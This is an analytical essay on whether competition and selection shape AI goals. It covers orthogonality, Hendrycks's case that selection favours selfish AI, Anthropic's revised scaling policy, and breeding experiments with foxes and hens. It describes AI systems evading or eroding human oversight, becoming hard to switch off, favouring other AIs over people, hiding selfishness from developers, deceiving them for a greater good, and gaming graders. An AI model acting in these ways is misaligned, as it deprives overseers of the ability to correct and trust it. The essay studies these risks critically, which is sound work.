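People describe a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds sheets of paper together. A complete physical description of the universe would include only particles and fields, not paperclips. As an agent's ontology (its account of what exists) becomes more accurate, the agent has to keep translating its old goal into the new account. According to the 2026 essay, it must also resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, while defending itself against rivals without that burden.

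The standard objection, given in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, is that an agent needs almost no extra resources to pursue intelligence as a means to another goal. A paperclip maximiser can do science "for now" and make paperclips later. Anyone who says it will lose to more curious rivals is claiming to know a better way to get paperclips than the agent does. If curiosity is useful, a sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this and behave as a curious agent would.

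The essay argues that this explains the agent's behaviour but not whether its goal will survive reflection and surprises. But a goal can survive reflection without being valuable in itself. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want the killings that would follow. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to stop caring about paperclips, because fewer would then be made. The essay also finds it contradictory that an AI could be clever enough to take over the world and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI could notice and not care, just as most people go on loving their children after learning that this love came from evolution.

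Intelligence is also an abstraction, and an agent can become more intelligent in many ways. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to reinterpret that goal every time its understanding changed, deciding which of those ways counted. It isn't obvious that this is easier than deciding what counts as a paperclip.

A more plausible disadvantage comes from building successors. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, discusses it in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He starts from Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser, which can gather resources exactly as its rivals do and differ only in how it finally uses them.

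Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the resources it would otherwise spend checking them. Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which would be pointless for an agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

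This makes an ongoing disadvantage believable, but nobody has measured it. If checking a successor takes a fixed amount of computation, the disadvantage becomes trivial as the agent's resources grow, but it could last if the computation needed rises in proportion to the successor's complexity. Even then, selection would favour agents that are careless about their successors or greedy for resources, and these agents needn't value intelligence at all.

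### Values that change without converging

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without forcing all agents to agree. Taylor calls this relationship oblique because it lies between two views that Taylor rejects. These are the orthogonal (right-angled) view, that goals are independent of intelligence, and the diagonal view, that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

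One of Taylor's arguments is that more intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences, so their values are not independent of their intelligence. An ideally rational agent gives every outcome a probability and a value, and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real agent has enough computation to do this in a complex world, so less intelligent agents have inconsistent preferences. Others can exploit the inconsistency, for instance by charging an agent a small fee to swap A for B, B for C and C for A again.

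Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. An ideal agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of a state of the world $w$, $r(a,w)$ is the result of the action in that state, and $U$ is the value of the result. Suppose one agent thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Another thinks that the chance of rain is two thirds, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. For the second agent, every term in the sum is two thirds of what it is for the first, so the two always make the same choice. Nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they differ in beliefs alone or in values too. Since beliefs change as an agent learns, Taylor doubts that any separate part of the agent holds values that stay the same.

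Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry a goal over from an old ontology to a new one, and suggests that paperclips seem most relevant at roughly the human level of intelligence. The 2026 essay borrows this point, and its author also thinks that changes in ontology have a direction.

Taylor's arguments cast doubt on whether a goal would stay exactly the same as an agent became much more intelligent. They give little support to the idea that it would turn into a love of intelligence. Consistency rules out some combinations of preferences, but as Taylor accepts, an agent could consistently prefer either paperclips or staples. An agent that tried in good faith to keep making diamonds as its understanding of physics improved could settle on any of several reasonable successors to its old concept of a diamond, none of which need involve intelligence.

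Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal and so quite close to Land's view. A commenter on the essay suggested 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it's unclear what such a number would measure, so it's best to treat the guess as a description of Taylor's intuition.

### Fitness across niches

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that intelligence, unlike a claw, which helps an animal only in some niches, helps wherever conditions change because it is "adaptation to adaptation itself". On this view, agents that keep improving their intelligence should overtake agents that merely fill the world with copies of one thing, provided the environment is varied.

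The author offers human history as weak evidence for this view. Drives that evolved for finding food and impressing mates now lead people to build rockets, study category theory and pursue chess even when it harms them. This suggests that a drive can broaden when an intelligent mind acts on it. But most of the broadening happened through culture, far too quickly for genetic selection to have favoured people who valued knowledge for its own sake. The history is therefore evidence about how learning and reflection change goals rather than about which goals selection favours.

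A commenter on the essay objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. They are well adapted to their surroundings, even though evolution improves them slowly. Small AI agents could copy themselves using very few resources and steal useful mechanisms from competitors, so huge numbers of simple, varied agents might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

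The reply is reasonable if the question is who would win a direct contest. But selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and by that measure ants have done very well alongside people. Intelligence may help an agent control its surroundings and still not be a trait that most successful agents share.

An audience member asked Carlsmith a similar question about locusts, suggesting that a superintelligence could release a mindless, self-copying blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith answered that the locusts would still need to build spaceships, solve new problems and perhaps fight intelligent enemies, but conceded that a blight might succeed for a while in the right conditions. Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness can be put on a single scale, since whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land.

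*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality takes too many resources to be the normal design, because a specialised system can exploit patterns that recur in its work. How steeply the resources needed rise with generality would then determine whether one general system, several of them or a great many specialists come to dominate. This counts against the strong orthogonality thesis, since a design that could serve any goal equally well would be wasteful. It also counts against the 2026 essay, because the most generally intelligent agents don't always win in a world of specialists.

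### An early winner

Competition might also end early. If one system gains a decisive advantage, it can disable its rivals and pursue a stupid goal indefinitely. Bostrom calls a world with a single agency in overall control a singleton. The 2026 essay treats an early end to competition as the crux and grants that it could happen.

The author replies that winning doesn't remove the need for intelligence. A singleton still has to repair itself, control its descendants, run a solar system and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. Berglas adds that any part of a single dominant AI that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest, so selection would start again inside it. Defenders of this view also point to empires such as Rome and Britain, which dominated their worlds for a time and then weakened and broke up.

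Carlsmith agrees that permanently preventing competition would take extraordinary foresight, because selection happens at many levels, including among the parts of one system. But after victory, a system would still need intelligence as a means to its goals. A singleton that wants paperclips has good reason to become intelligent enough to guard them, but that gives it no reason to value intelligence more than paperclips. The comparison with empires is also imperfect, since no emperor could copy his own values exactly into every official. Software might be able to do this, although an agent that keeps redesigning itself would find it harder than one that only makes copies.

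Commenters on Berglas's article pointed out that an AI with a head start could protect its goal from changes and destroy new rivals while they were still weak. The earlier arithmetic supports this point because, if one round takes a day, a rival with a 1% advantage that starts as one system in a thousand needs almost two years to draw level. A dominant AI that was watching for rivals would have plenty of time to stop it. Differences in running cost matter only if competition lasts long enough, and a dominant AI would have a strong incentive to end it.

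### What could be tested

The difference between possible and likely minds is a matter of definition. The other three premises are empirical, and the author of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists findings that would count against them:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
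- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
- Reflection doesn't usually unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AI.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

The list makes the argument much easier to assess, although some of the items are weaker tests than they appear. If models drifted away from their training targets, that would support Taylor as much as Land, unless they drifted towards intelligence in particular. OpenAI's o3 seems to have changed its motives during training for capabilities, but towards pleasing the grader. Agents that optimise for intelligence could also beat agents with narrow goals simply because the narrow agents plan badly, so a fair test would use narrow agents that understand the value of intelligence and postpone their reward.

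Researchers could run that contest in a simulated world by giving two groups of agents the same ability to learn and plan, and letting both design their own successors. One group would value its own growing abilities, while the other would value some arbitrary object and be free to put off collecting it. If the groups grew equally fast, having a fixed goal would not slow growth in that world. If the collectors fell behind, the researchers could remove the need to check successors and see whether the gap closed. A third group that valued only growth would show whether any advantage came from valuing intelligence or merely from using no resources on other goals.

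## The view that competition favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will produce agents much like one that values only its own growth. Such an agent devotes no resources to paperclips, to checking its successors or to people. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become the dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

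### The conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks takes three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection occurs in any population with:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Retention is usually called inheritance, but Hendrycks wants a word that covers things that don't reproduce, such as web browsers. Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and now promotes a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread to a rival's product.

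AI development seems to meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and individuals adapt models to different jobs, which creates variation. Developers build new models by modifying old ones, and when they train from scratch they still reuse architectures, data and training environments. Users adopt some models and abandon others, and competitors imitate the popular ones.

Hendrycks thinks the only remaining question is how strong selection will be. He expects it to be stronger when there are many varied AI systems, when they change quickly and when economic or military competition is intense. How much selection changes AI systems depends on the number of generations rather than years, and systems that modify themselves might go through many generations in minutes.

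But the three conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, which is why some critics reply that people could domesticate AI. So Hendrycks also has to show that selfish systems would be fitter than unselfish ones.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it helps others to spread theirs. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Although no lion intends to spread its genes, a gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear. In the same sense, an AI that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly, whatever its goal. For simplicity, Hendrycks also calls AI systems selfish if they are altruistic towards one another but not towards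 people.

This definition is so broad that it arguably covers power looms, which spread at the expense of hand weavers. That makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but harder to show that its spread would be a catastrophe.

### From market pressure to a trait

In Hendrycks's main example, companies give AI agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, plus some profitable illegal things. The company earns more and expands. Its competitors copy the agent or lose business, and the weaker constraint becomes common. This can happen even if no company wants a criminal AI, as long as they all prefer the agent with the better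 results.

Hendrycks expects human oversight to erode in a similar way. If an agent goes for months without needing correction, checking its work looks like a waste of money. Companies then stop checking and may give the agent access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Competition could also favour agents that merely appear useful, or that are hard to switch off. A company is more likely to deactivate an agent that is easy to remove than one that is closely integrated into its daily operations.

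The example about the law depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is $5,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is $20,000, so it isn't. In the second case, an agent that judged the odds correctly would obey the law and do as well as an agent that always obeys it. On these assumptions, a weaker constraint can help a company but never hurt it.

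In practice, the weaker constraint could lower the agent's fitness. The agent might misjudge the odds, or a bank that learned of its instructions might refuse to deal with it, even if the agent never broke the law.

Armies face similar pressure. Hendrycks imagines a war in which giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but refusing means certain defeat because the enemy has already done so. Leaders might well accept the risk, and a readiness to fight without human approval would then spread among AI weapons. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how competition can make everyone worse off. If both sides run an independent 10% risk, there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control, and neither has gained an advantage.

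As historical evidence, Hendrycks points out that AI has become harder to understand as it has become more capable. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself, and LLMs acquired abilities that their developers hadn't planned. Developers gave up transparency for performance, which supports part of the argument. But AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue, so this history doesn't show that competition favours selfishness.

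### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks writes that selfish behaviour doesn't require selfish intentions, but he also says that selfish AI systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". That is a claim about motives, and it doesn't follow from his definition.

Parents usually care about their children for the children's own sake, so their motives are altruistic. But their care also spreads the parents' genes, which makes it selfish in the evolutionary sense. Conversely, someone who babysits for long hours purely for money, and has fewer children as a result, has a selfish motive but helps another family's genes to spread.

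If people prefer to keep and copy AI systems that care about them, caring about people helps a system spread. Selection for evolutionary selfishness could then produce AI systems with altruistic motives.

Developers may be able to weed out uncaring systems before they can pretend to care successfully, which takes patience, skill at deception and awareness of their own situation. This would weaken the objection, based again on the argument about weaker constraints, that a pretender would be copied just as often as a caring system and could also cheat whenever cheating helped it. A caring system might also break rules, for example by deceiving its developers to stop a more dangerous AI from taking over. That flexibility would make it more competitive but wouldn't reassure anyone who wanted an honest system.

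A caring system also doesn't have to grow more slowly than one that only copies itself. Like the paperclip maximiser, it could postpone pursuing its goal until competition eases.

The distinction undermines the argument that natural selection will give AI systems uncaring motives. It does less to answer the worry that people will lose their jobs and influence, because companies could replace workers even with AI systems that care about them.

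### When selection favours helping

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour an animal that helps others at its own expense. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads when

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the fitness cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their relatedness. In a population where agents meet in pairs, $r$ is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is one.

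Suppose the helper loses one copy and the recipient gains three. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so $rb$ is 1.5, which is more than the one copy lost, and selection favours helping. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so $rb$ is 0.375 and selection opposes helping. Exact copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

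Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will tend to favour one another over people, to whom they are not similarly related. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, but the correct version leads to the same conclusion.

Relatedness in this sense can arise without shared ancestry. Critics suggest that AI systems might read one another's code and choose to deal only with cooperators. Suppose half the agents are helpers, and inspection lets helpers meet other helpers 70% of the time, while non-helpers meet helpers 30% of the time. Relatedness is then 0.4. With the same cost and benefit as before, a helper gains 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 copies on average and a non-helper gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so helping spreads. If less reliable inspection changes the rates to 60% and 40%, helpers gain 0.8 and non-helpers 1.2, so helping declines.

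Inspection could also protect groups of cooperators from egoists. Such groups may outcompete groups of egoists, but an egoist inside a cooperative group can do better still. It might get in by pretending to cooperate, or arise there by mutation. Inspection would expose egoists that pretend, and AI systems that wanted to preserve their goals would take care not to create egoists through mutation.

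This would be easier with ordinary programs than with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical parameters that nobody can simply read. But checking whether two files are identical is easy, so exact copies would find it easiest to trust one another.

Even perfect inspection would mainly help AI systems cooperate with each other. Hendrycks argues that competition between groups makes their members kinder to each other and more hostile to outsiders, as in chimpanzee troops. He also doesn't expect reciprocity to protect people for long, because a far more capable AI would gain as little from trading favours with us as we do from trading favours with ravens. He doesn't rely on AI becoming more moral as it becomes more intelligent, because that would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans and AI systems choose to act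 on them.

For now, however, people can reward AI systems by copying them. If an AI loses one copy by helping people but gains two from satisfied users, it has a net gain of one copy, and helping spreads even when relatedness is zero. This works only while people decide which systems to copy and can tell real help from apparent help. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's control as companies hand more decisions to AI.

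### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks recommends several layers of protection because each has weaknesses. One is to train an AI to consult a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace people with AI systems that feel more pleasure. Kantian delegates would object to killing people but wouldn't insist on making them happy. The two groups could compromise by keeping people alive and looking after their wellbeing.

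Another layer is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Hendrycks also wants tools that search neural networks for signs of deception. He warns that evolution could make a test of honesty ineffective by favouring systems that sincerely believe their harmful plans are safe.

He suggests restraining systems that are already dangerous with an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's idea of a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Many AI systems, with help from people, would band together against any AI that tried to seize power. This would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the coalition turned against people.

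Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to agree on international limits. He advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would leave people less able to influence which systems survive. He would also avoid building systems that can suffer.

Hendrycks's argument implies that a company that installs an artificial conscience will fall behind competitors that don't if the conscience blocks profitable actions. The technical remedies therefore depend on customers rewarding them or on rules that apply to everyone. Hendrycks seems to recognise this, since he urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure.

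### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks since 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. It replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

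Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

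Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. An executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

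This is much like Hendrycks's example of the weakened constraint, because a company added exceptions to a strict rule with its competitors in mind. But the rule governs Anthropic's conduct, so changing it doesn't show that Claude became more selfish. Anthropic also acted before any pause had made it lose its position, so this is an example of a company anticipating competition rather than of competition eliminating careful companies. Unclear tests would have been a problem even without competitors.

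Anthropic has since stressed that it can still pause in other circumstances. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promises to "strongly consider" doing so, which is weaker than its original commitment.

Competition can spread safety measures as well as weaken them. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months of its first one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but objects that Anthropic has to keep racing to set this example, which encourages others to race too. Even so, safety measures can help companies compete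 for staff who care about them.

### Telling competition from choice

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Hendrycks could agree that people make these choices and still argue that competition determines which choices survive. To decide between these views, researchers would need to find out whether developers with different intentions end up with different systems.

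Researchers could compare developers that express different values but sell to the same customers. If the constraints on their models became looser and more alike over time, competition would be the likely cause. Lasting differences that matched the developers' stated values would be evidence that the developers' choices matter more than competition.

Researchers could also follow one developer as its lead grows and shrinks. If it delayed risky models only when it was comfortably ahead, competition would be limiting its caution. Anthropic recently postponed the early training of its next model to give safety work six more weeks, and Amodei described the company's delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is some evidence for deliberate choice, but a short delay doesn't show what the company would do if a careless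 competitor were about to overtake it.

The Price equation suggests another measurement. Suppose a strict model and a lax one have equal numbers of users, and over a year the lax model's users grow by 50% while the strict model's stay the same. The strict model's share falls from 50% to 40% without either company changing its model, and this fall is the selection term. If the companies also loosen their models, that change is part of the transmission term, but competition may still be the cause, because companies fear losing users. If companies repeatedly loosened their models after competitors' releases, that would be evidence of this.

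A law requiring every developer to meet the same safety standard would provide a further test. If companies that had refused to meet the standard alone readily accepted the law, competition had probably deterred them. If they still resisted even though their competitors faced the same costs, they probably hadn't wanted the standard anyway.

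## The view that human choosers can breed safe AI

Dog breeding and AI development both meet the three conditions for natural selection, yet most dogs are friendly. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this example to answer Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI selfish. They accept that AI systems undergo selection in this broad sense, but argue that people do the selecting and can select for obedience and gentleness.

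Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks switches between two definitions of natural selection. The three conditions cover any kind of selection, including a breeder's. Only "blind" selection, which no intelligent agent guides, tends to produce selfish creatures. Hendrycks ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it determines which traits result.

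### How Darwinian a process is

Boudry and Friederich borrow a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In his scheme, each process has a position in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether a small change in a trait makes only a small difference to fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Most wild animals are close to the paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Computer viruses are a marginal case, because the more infectious ones spread more but few ever mutate. Empires are also marginal, because they grow and displace one another without having offspring.

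AI development differs from the paradigm case in several ways:

| Feature | Wild animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Training and deliberate redesign |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete replacement |
| Inheritance | Mostly from one or two parents | From earlier models, rivals' products and open-source releases |
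| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, without a plan | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when companies copy one another's innovations, because lines of descent become mixed. This is one of their weaker points, since copying can spread a bad trait as easily as a good one. Hendrycks illustrates retention with a case of such copying, Microsoft's adoption of Chrome's technology.

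Intelligent agents can guide evolution by deciding which variants to create and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the second decision more important, so they put most weight on the last row of the table. A breeder who relies entirely on random mutations still decides which traits count as success.

### Domesticated AI

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated, and animals that escape and breed freely are feral. AI systems are domesticated for now, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry (2025) adds in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version of the argument, that companies rush to correct chatbots that do things like encourage suicide, and that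 some models have become so cautious that customers find them boring.

A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeding can also leave old traits in place. Boudry points out that after thousands of years under human control, dogs still bite and cattle still kick when distressed. LLMs have no wild ancestors, but they learn from the writing of people, who have a strong instinct for self-preservation.

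Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies necessarily makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

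These examples show that competition can reward safety, but they apply to AI only where an unsafe product harms its customers and they can tell what went wrong. An airline's passengers die when its planes crash, but a company whose AI agent quietly breaks the law may profit.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. General-purpose AI can fail in so many ways that regulators may be unable to list them all, and engineers don't understand how neural networks produce their results. The authors reply, correctly, that breeders improved crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, but they also note that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. People who don't understand what they are breeding can still select on purpose, but they can also let through traits that nobody wanted.

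### When AI would stop being domesticated

The comparison with domestication fails if people lose control of which systems get copied. Through human error or someone's deliberate choice, AI systems might start to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight over a factory and the winners use it to make more of their kind. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such competition would probably produce dominant AI systems that resist being switched off.

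Proponents of this view don't think selection would be blind if AI systems designed their own successors, because such systems would plan their evolution, perhaps more carefully than people ever have. This is true, but foresight protects people only if the planner cares about them. For example, a system whose goal was to make paperclips would select successors that were good at making paperclips.

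They also do not accept that selfish systems could evolve by hiding their selfishness from the people selecting them, since a system would have a reason to hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. They acknowledge that deceptive AI could be catastrophic for other reasons.

In the shorter article, Boudry says that only blind, unguided evolution tends to produce selfishness. Animal breeding can test this claim, because breeders choose deliberately and researchers have measured the results.

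### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment of this kind began in the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes how Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. The experimenters put a hand into each fox's cage and bred from the animals that reacted least fearfully. Within about ten generations, the foxes' behaviour had changed markedly.

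Popular accounts go much further, claiming that Belyaev began with wild foxes and that selecting only for tameness also gave them floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome because Darwin had noticed similar traits in many domesticated animals. If these accounts were true, selecting for one disposition would reliably bring a set of other traits with it.

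Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to Prince Edward Island, Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. The farmers selected for coat colour, including white markings, and experts of the time associated docility with fertility. A fur-trade promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. In 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment, all the mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, was of Canadian origin. Photographs from the 1920s show a farmer feeding the island's foxes and holding one in his arms. White patches and floppy ears also predated Belyaev's experiment.

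Some of these traits were still more common in foxes selected for tameness than in unselected ones. White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Lord and colleagues argue that even the large differences could be due to chance, because both groups descend from a small number of animals.

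A better test of whether the traits go together is to compare individuals within the selected group. If white patches spread because they are linked to tameness, the tamest foxes should be the most likely to have them. Lord and colleagues required evidence of this link but found no published data showing it. They also required that a trait appear or become much more common when selection for tameness begins, and be significantly more frequent in the selected population. None of the traits they examined met all three requirements in foxes or in any of seven other mammals.

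Other researchers disputed this conclusion. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published comment on the paper, accepts some of its points about the foxes' origins but argues that its requirements are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domesticated animals share. Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, disputes the claim that the changes were already there. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she says less than 10% of farm foxes weren't very fearful or aggressive.

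This dispute doesn't affect the most relevant result, which is that deliberate selection on temperament worked quickly. Lord and colleagues attribute the speed to selection spreading a trait some of the foxes already had, and Trut's figure fits that explanation. Belyaev had less success with wild river otters. Few bred in captivity, and he gave up.

A developer choosing among finished models faces a similar limit, because selection can't preserve honesty if none of the candidates is honest. But the developer can try to add honesty through further training, whereas Belyaev could only breed from the foxes he had.

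The fox experiment was also an easy case for domestication because the experimenters fed and housed all the foxes, which only had to be tame. AI developers want systems that behave well and do useful work. Egg producers have a similar problem.

### Hens chosen singly and by the cage

Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. The geneticist William Muir wondered whether breeding could solve the problem. But a hen may lay more eggs by keeping its cage-mates away from the food, in which case breeding from the best layers would also select for aggression.

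Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, describe the breeder's options with a number $g$, which sets how much the other birds in the cage count towards a bird's score. The score of bird $i$ can be written as

$$I_i = P_i + g\sum_{j\neq i} P_j$$

where $P_i$ is the bird's own output and the sum adds up the output of its cage-mates. If $g$ is 0, the breeder selects individuals. If it is 1, every bird in a cage gets the same score and the breeder selects whole cages.

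Suppose that in a cage of nine, an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than a peaceful one would, but causes each of the other eight hens to lay 10 fewer. Aggression then adds 20 to the hen's score when $g$ is 0 and subtracts 60 when $g$ is 1. The two effects cancel when $g$ is 0.25, so even a modest weight on the cage-mates turns selection against this kind of aggression.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment with $g$ set to 1, begun in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement by the third. Unselected hens living alone, with no cage-mates to attack them, died at a rate of 9.1%.

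Muir's gentler hens also produced more eggs. Over the same period, the number for each hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens lived longer. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the daily rate of laying rose by about a third.

Because Muir kept the unselected hens in single cages, this experiment can't rule out that conditions in the shared cages improved for other reasons. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison that avoids this problem. It tested three lines of hens from the same original stock, all with untrimmed beaks, and housed each line both alone and in cages of 12. The third line had spent another 20 years in a commercial breeding programme that selected hens mainly for their output in single cages.

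| Line | Egg output in single cages | Egg output in cages of 12 | Deaths by 58 weeks in cages of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by whole cages | Middle | Highest | 20% |
| Unselected | Lowest | Below the cage-selected line | 54% |
| Commercial | Highest | Below the cage-selected line | 89% |

The commercial result is a problem for Boudry's claim that only blind evolution tends to produce selfishness. The breeders were intelligent people with a plan, and they did not want hens that killed one another. But they selected for egg production, and the hens they bred laid more eggs but could hardly live together.

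The breeders hadn't rewarded aggression directly, either. A hen alone in a cage has no others to attack, so aggression had no effect on its score. The results don't show whether aggression was a hitchhiking trait that came with the genes for high output or whether it increased by chance while nobody was selecting against it.

The comparison has other limits. The 2013 paper describes it as a direct comparison of individual and group selection, but the commercial line came from a separate breeding programme, not a second arm of Muir's experiment, and the two could have differed in many ways. The researchers also used bright light and left the beaks untrimmed so any aggression would show. Commercial farms dim the lights and trim beaks, so they would expect far fewer deaths.

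Muir and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on Japanese quail. They selected two groups of birds for weight at 43 days, ranking both the same way. The 16 birds in each cage had the same father in one group and all different fathers in the other. Birds that died before the weighing, usually because of fighting or pecking, counted as weighing nothing.

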